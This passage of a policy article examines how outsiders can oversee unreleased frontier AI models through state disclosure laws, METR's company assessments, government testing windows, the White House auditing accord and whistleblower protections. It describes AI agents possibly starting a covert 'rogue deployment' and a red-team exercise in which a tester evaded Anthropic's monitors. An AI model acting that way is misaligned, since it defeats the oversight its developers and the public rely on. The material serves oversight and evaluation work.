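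Federal records reveal little more. In January 2024 the White House said it had compelled developers to report safety test results and other information under Biden's order, but it did not publish the reports.

New York is still building the capacity to review the information developers will disclose. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, less than four months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Funding may be less of a problem than staffing, because the law makes large developers pay the office's costs.

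California's first report could still be informative, even without names. A count of zero incidents would suggest that OpenAI had not reported the Hugging Face intrusion as a critical safety incident, or that the state had not yet reviewed the company's report. A count of three, for example, would reveal little about unreleased models, because companies have to state whether an incident involved internal use but the published report doesn't have to separate those cases.

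## Outside testers, auditors and employees who speak out

Regulators get little more than summaries, so outsiders learn the most about unreleased models from testers the companies let in and employees who talk without permission.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI agents internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing or agreeing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. The work had four steps:

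1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
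4. METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have kept a large one going once the company tried to find it and shut it down.

METR could test the models' abilities itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth, which they would need to hide a large operation.

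Facts about the companies were harder to check. METR expected that monitors could catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, because the models needed that reasoning for hard tasks. METR tested how well the models did without it, but relied on the companies for details of the models' architecture and for assurances that the companies had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

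METR got better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring when David Rein spent three weeks inside the company. Rein played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes, the nearest human equivalent of a model's reasoning. METR's website now lists a similar exercise at OpenAI.

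None of the evidence METR listed would have revealed a stronger model that a company had left out. A company's most capable model could also change during the assessment. Anthropic's staff, for example, got access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after the assessment began.

Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore have withdrawn, and readers would have seen a report on three companies without knowing there had been a fourth. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned that they had done so only where it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions.

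METR says it accepted these terms because it needs good relations with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. As a reader commented below METR's summary, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

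METR has still criticised a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report that argued its models posed little risk through automated research, and found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and published both its original review and an updated one. Anthropic's argument relied on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether the company was right to leave that material out.

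METR (2026) explains that Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 for METR's review, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. An outsider who trusts METR can learn something from such a review without seeing the redacted passages.

### How long government testers get

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also test models by agreement with the companies, usually shortly before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures on how long testers get. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, but most entries quote the developers' own system cards.

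| Model | UK institute | US centre | Private nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | METR: three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Seven days at most | Not stated | Apollo Research: less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Eight days | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three working days | One week | Apollo Research: no formal assessment |

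The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of this kind. The British institute had less than a sixth of that for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research got its first version of the model 12 days before release but decided the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. The list covers only cases with a published duration, so other testers may have had more or less time.

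A poor test score is even weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have had only brief access to the model. What testers can see also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers. A small but growing number of projects with government institutes also had access to chains of thought or internal documents. The British institute publishes more than most government testers, although Brundage and colleagues still consider the amount limited.

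The US administration's voluntary framework could allow longer tests. Its 30-day window contains about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU's figure, but companies can offer less time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order behind it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise".

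### Who the American testers answer to

The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former government officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

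A month earlier, The Information had published a similar account, citing a White House official. According to Reuters' summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The two stories differ in detail, but together they are fairly good evidence that control of the centre was shifting, because one relied on former officials and the other on a serving one.

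Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Congress was already asking why in August, so the move reported in October can't by itself explain it. But according to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before that report. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre stopped publishing because of their involvement, the changes of leadership or a shortage of staff. CAISSI may still be telling officials a good deal about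 new models, but the public can no longer judge the quality of its work.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 would also bring in private auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it provides for board oversight too. The accord had no dates at first. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. The task force and the companies agreed on some dates for the accord in December.

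*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines for AI labs. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

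So an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself. There is no deadline for finishing the audit or publishing the findings.

The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas the first state audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The administration was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine, but for now it prefers cooperation. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

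Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the agreement has a serious gap. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026), she points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls instead of a demanding auditor.

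Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so Desai would probably gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors. That is reason for caution about her remedy, but anyone can check the gap by reading the accord. Brundage and colleagues had called for similar safeguards eight months before the companies signed it. Some of that group also work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

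### Who chooses, who pays and who reads

The table compares METR's pilot and the accord with what Brundage and colleagues propose.

| | METR's pilot | White House accord | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company agrees to work with METR | The company | The company may choose, but from accredited auditors on standard terms |
| Who pays? | Donors support METR, and companies provide model access | Presumably the company | Preferably someone else, such as an insurer or a fund run by a regulator |
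| What does the assessor examine? | Internal agents and how the company monitors them | The company's safety controls | The whole company, including internal models, chips and decisions |
| Who reads the result? | The company gets a private report, and the public gets one on all participants | A committee of the company's board | The board and some regulators get everything, and the public gets a summary |
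| What follows a failure? | Bad publicity, if the company stays in | The company's own team deals with it | The auditor recommends fixes, and can draw adverse conclusions if the company refuses access |

Payment is the hardest of these to fix. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the current fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

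In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for an auditor to stay below those limits easily. If one firm audited all six signatories and nobody else, and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. It could find more clients outside frontier AI, but companies may worry that an auditor with many clients will carry secrets from one to another.

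Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or the industry could pay through a levy. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The accord's first deadline is the last day of that year, but none of its published dates is about payment.

### What an audit could find

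An "audit" can be anything from a few weeks of questions to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four levels of assurance to show how far a reader can rely on the result. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors could find | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Undisclosed models, and any deliberate concealment |
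| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice, and test results chosen to look good | Undisclosed training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
| 4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

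By these definitions, METR's pilot falls between levels 1 and 2. It covered whole companies and their internal models, which goes beyond level 1. But level 2 would also require records of how each company used its chips, samples of training logs and interviews with staff in several departments.

Levels 1 and 2 can miss a hidden model because the auditors look only at what they know about. Suppose that 2% of the changes to a training pipeline skipped a required human review. An auditor who checked 100 changes at random would find at least one of them with a probability of

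1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

However, if the company had left a whole project out of the records, the auditor could check every change on the list and never find it. At level 3, auditors would compare the company's declared projects with a full account of its computing, so a large undeclared training run would show up as chip time not used by any declared project.

A company can also mislead an auditor without hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues describe how an accurate audit of a company's best-known product can miss an internal version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions. They call this "portfolio blindness" and recommend that auditors examine the whole company.

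They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. The accord's published dates don't specify a level. An auditor hired on 31 December could finish a level 1 review fairly quickly, but could not finish a level 2 review by the end of January.

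Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to audits. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the new state laws, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. People to do the work are scarcer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff who evaluate the safety of frontier AI.

### Employees who speak out

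Employees see much of what auditors have to ask for, but their contracts can keep them quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, refused. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Before the report, outsiders who heard little criticism from former staff couldn't know that a contract might be the reason.

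The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation.

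California's SB 53 has met part of that request since January 2026. It protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The new protection doesn't cover an engineer in another role who notices something alarming, or anyone who goes to a newspaper.

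American federal law also distinguishes between officials and the press. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an employee may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect people who report serious dangers from AI even if no law has been broken. The EU's whistleblower directive, by contrast, protects some people who go public, for instance when officials have failed to act on an earlier report. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act.

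Leaks have nevertheless revealed things that companies had decided not to publish. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but had not told the public, partly because the hacker had taken no customer data.

Sometimes outsiders can check a leak against later documents. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days and that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. According to figures miclchen collected, METR's work on o3 and a smaller model took 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's, while OpenAI had begun recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before its release. The leak was right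 that testing had become much shorter, but not every tester had less than a week.

A leak can prove more when the source provides documents. The OpenAI agreements were strong evidence because the disputed terms were in writing. Two dozen people who call an unreleased model "far more powerful" give outsiders nothing comparable to examine. Someone who works on one project may not know about a safeguard elsewhere in the company. If a report is false, the company may be unable to correct it without revealing more than it wants to.

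An employee who suspects that their company is hiding a training run could tell an auditor, who could check the computing records without publishing anything about the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for such reports and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for employees who reveal undeclared computing or theft.

Leaks are least likely where a company lets very few people see a model. If 1,000 employees know about it and each has an independent 0.5% chance of telling someone outside in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If only ten know, the chance is about 5%. A model known only to a handful of executives and researchers could therefore stay secret for years.
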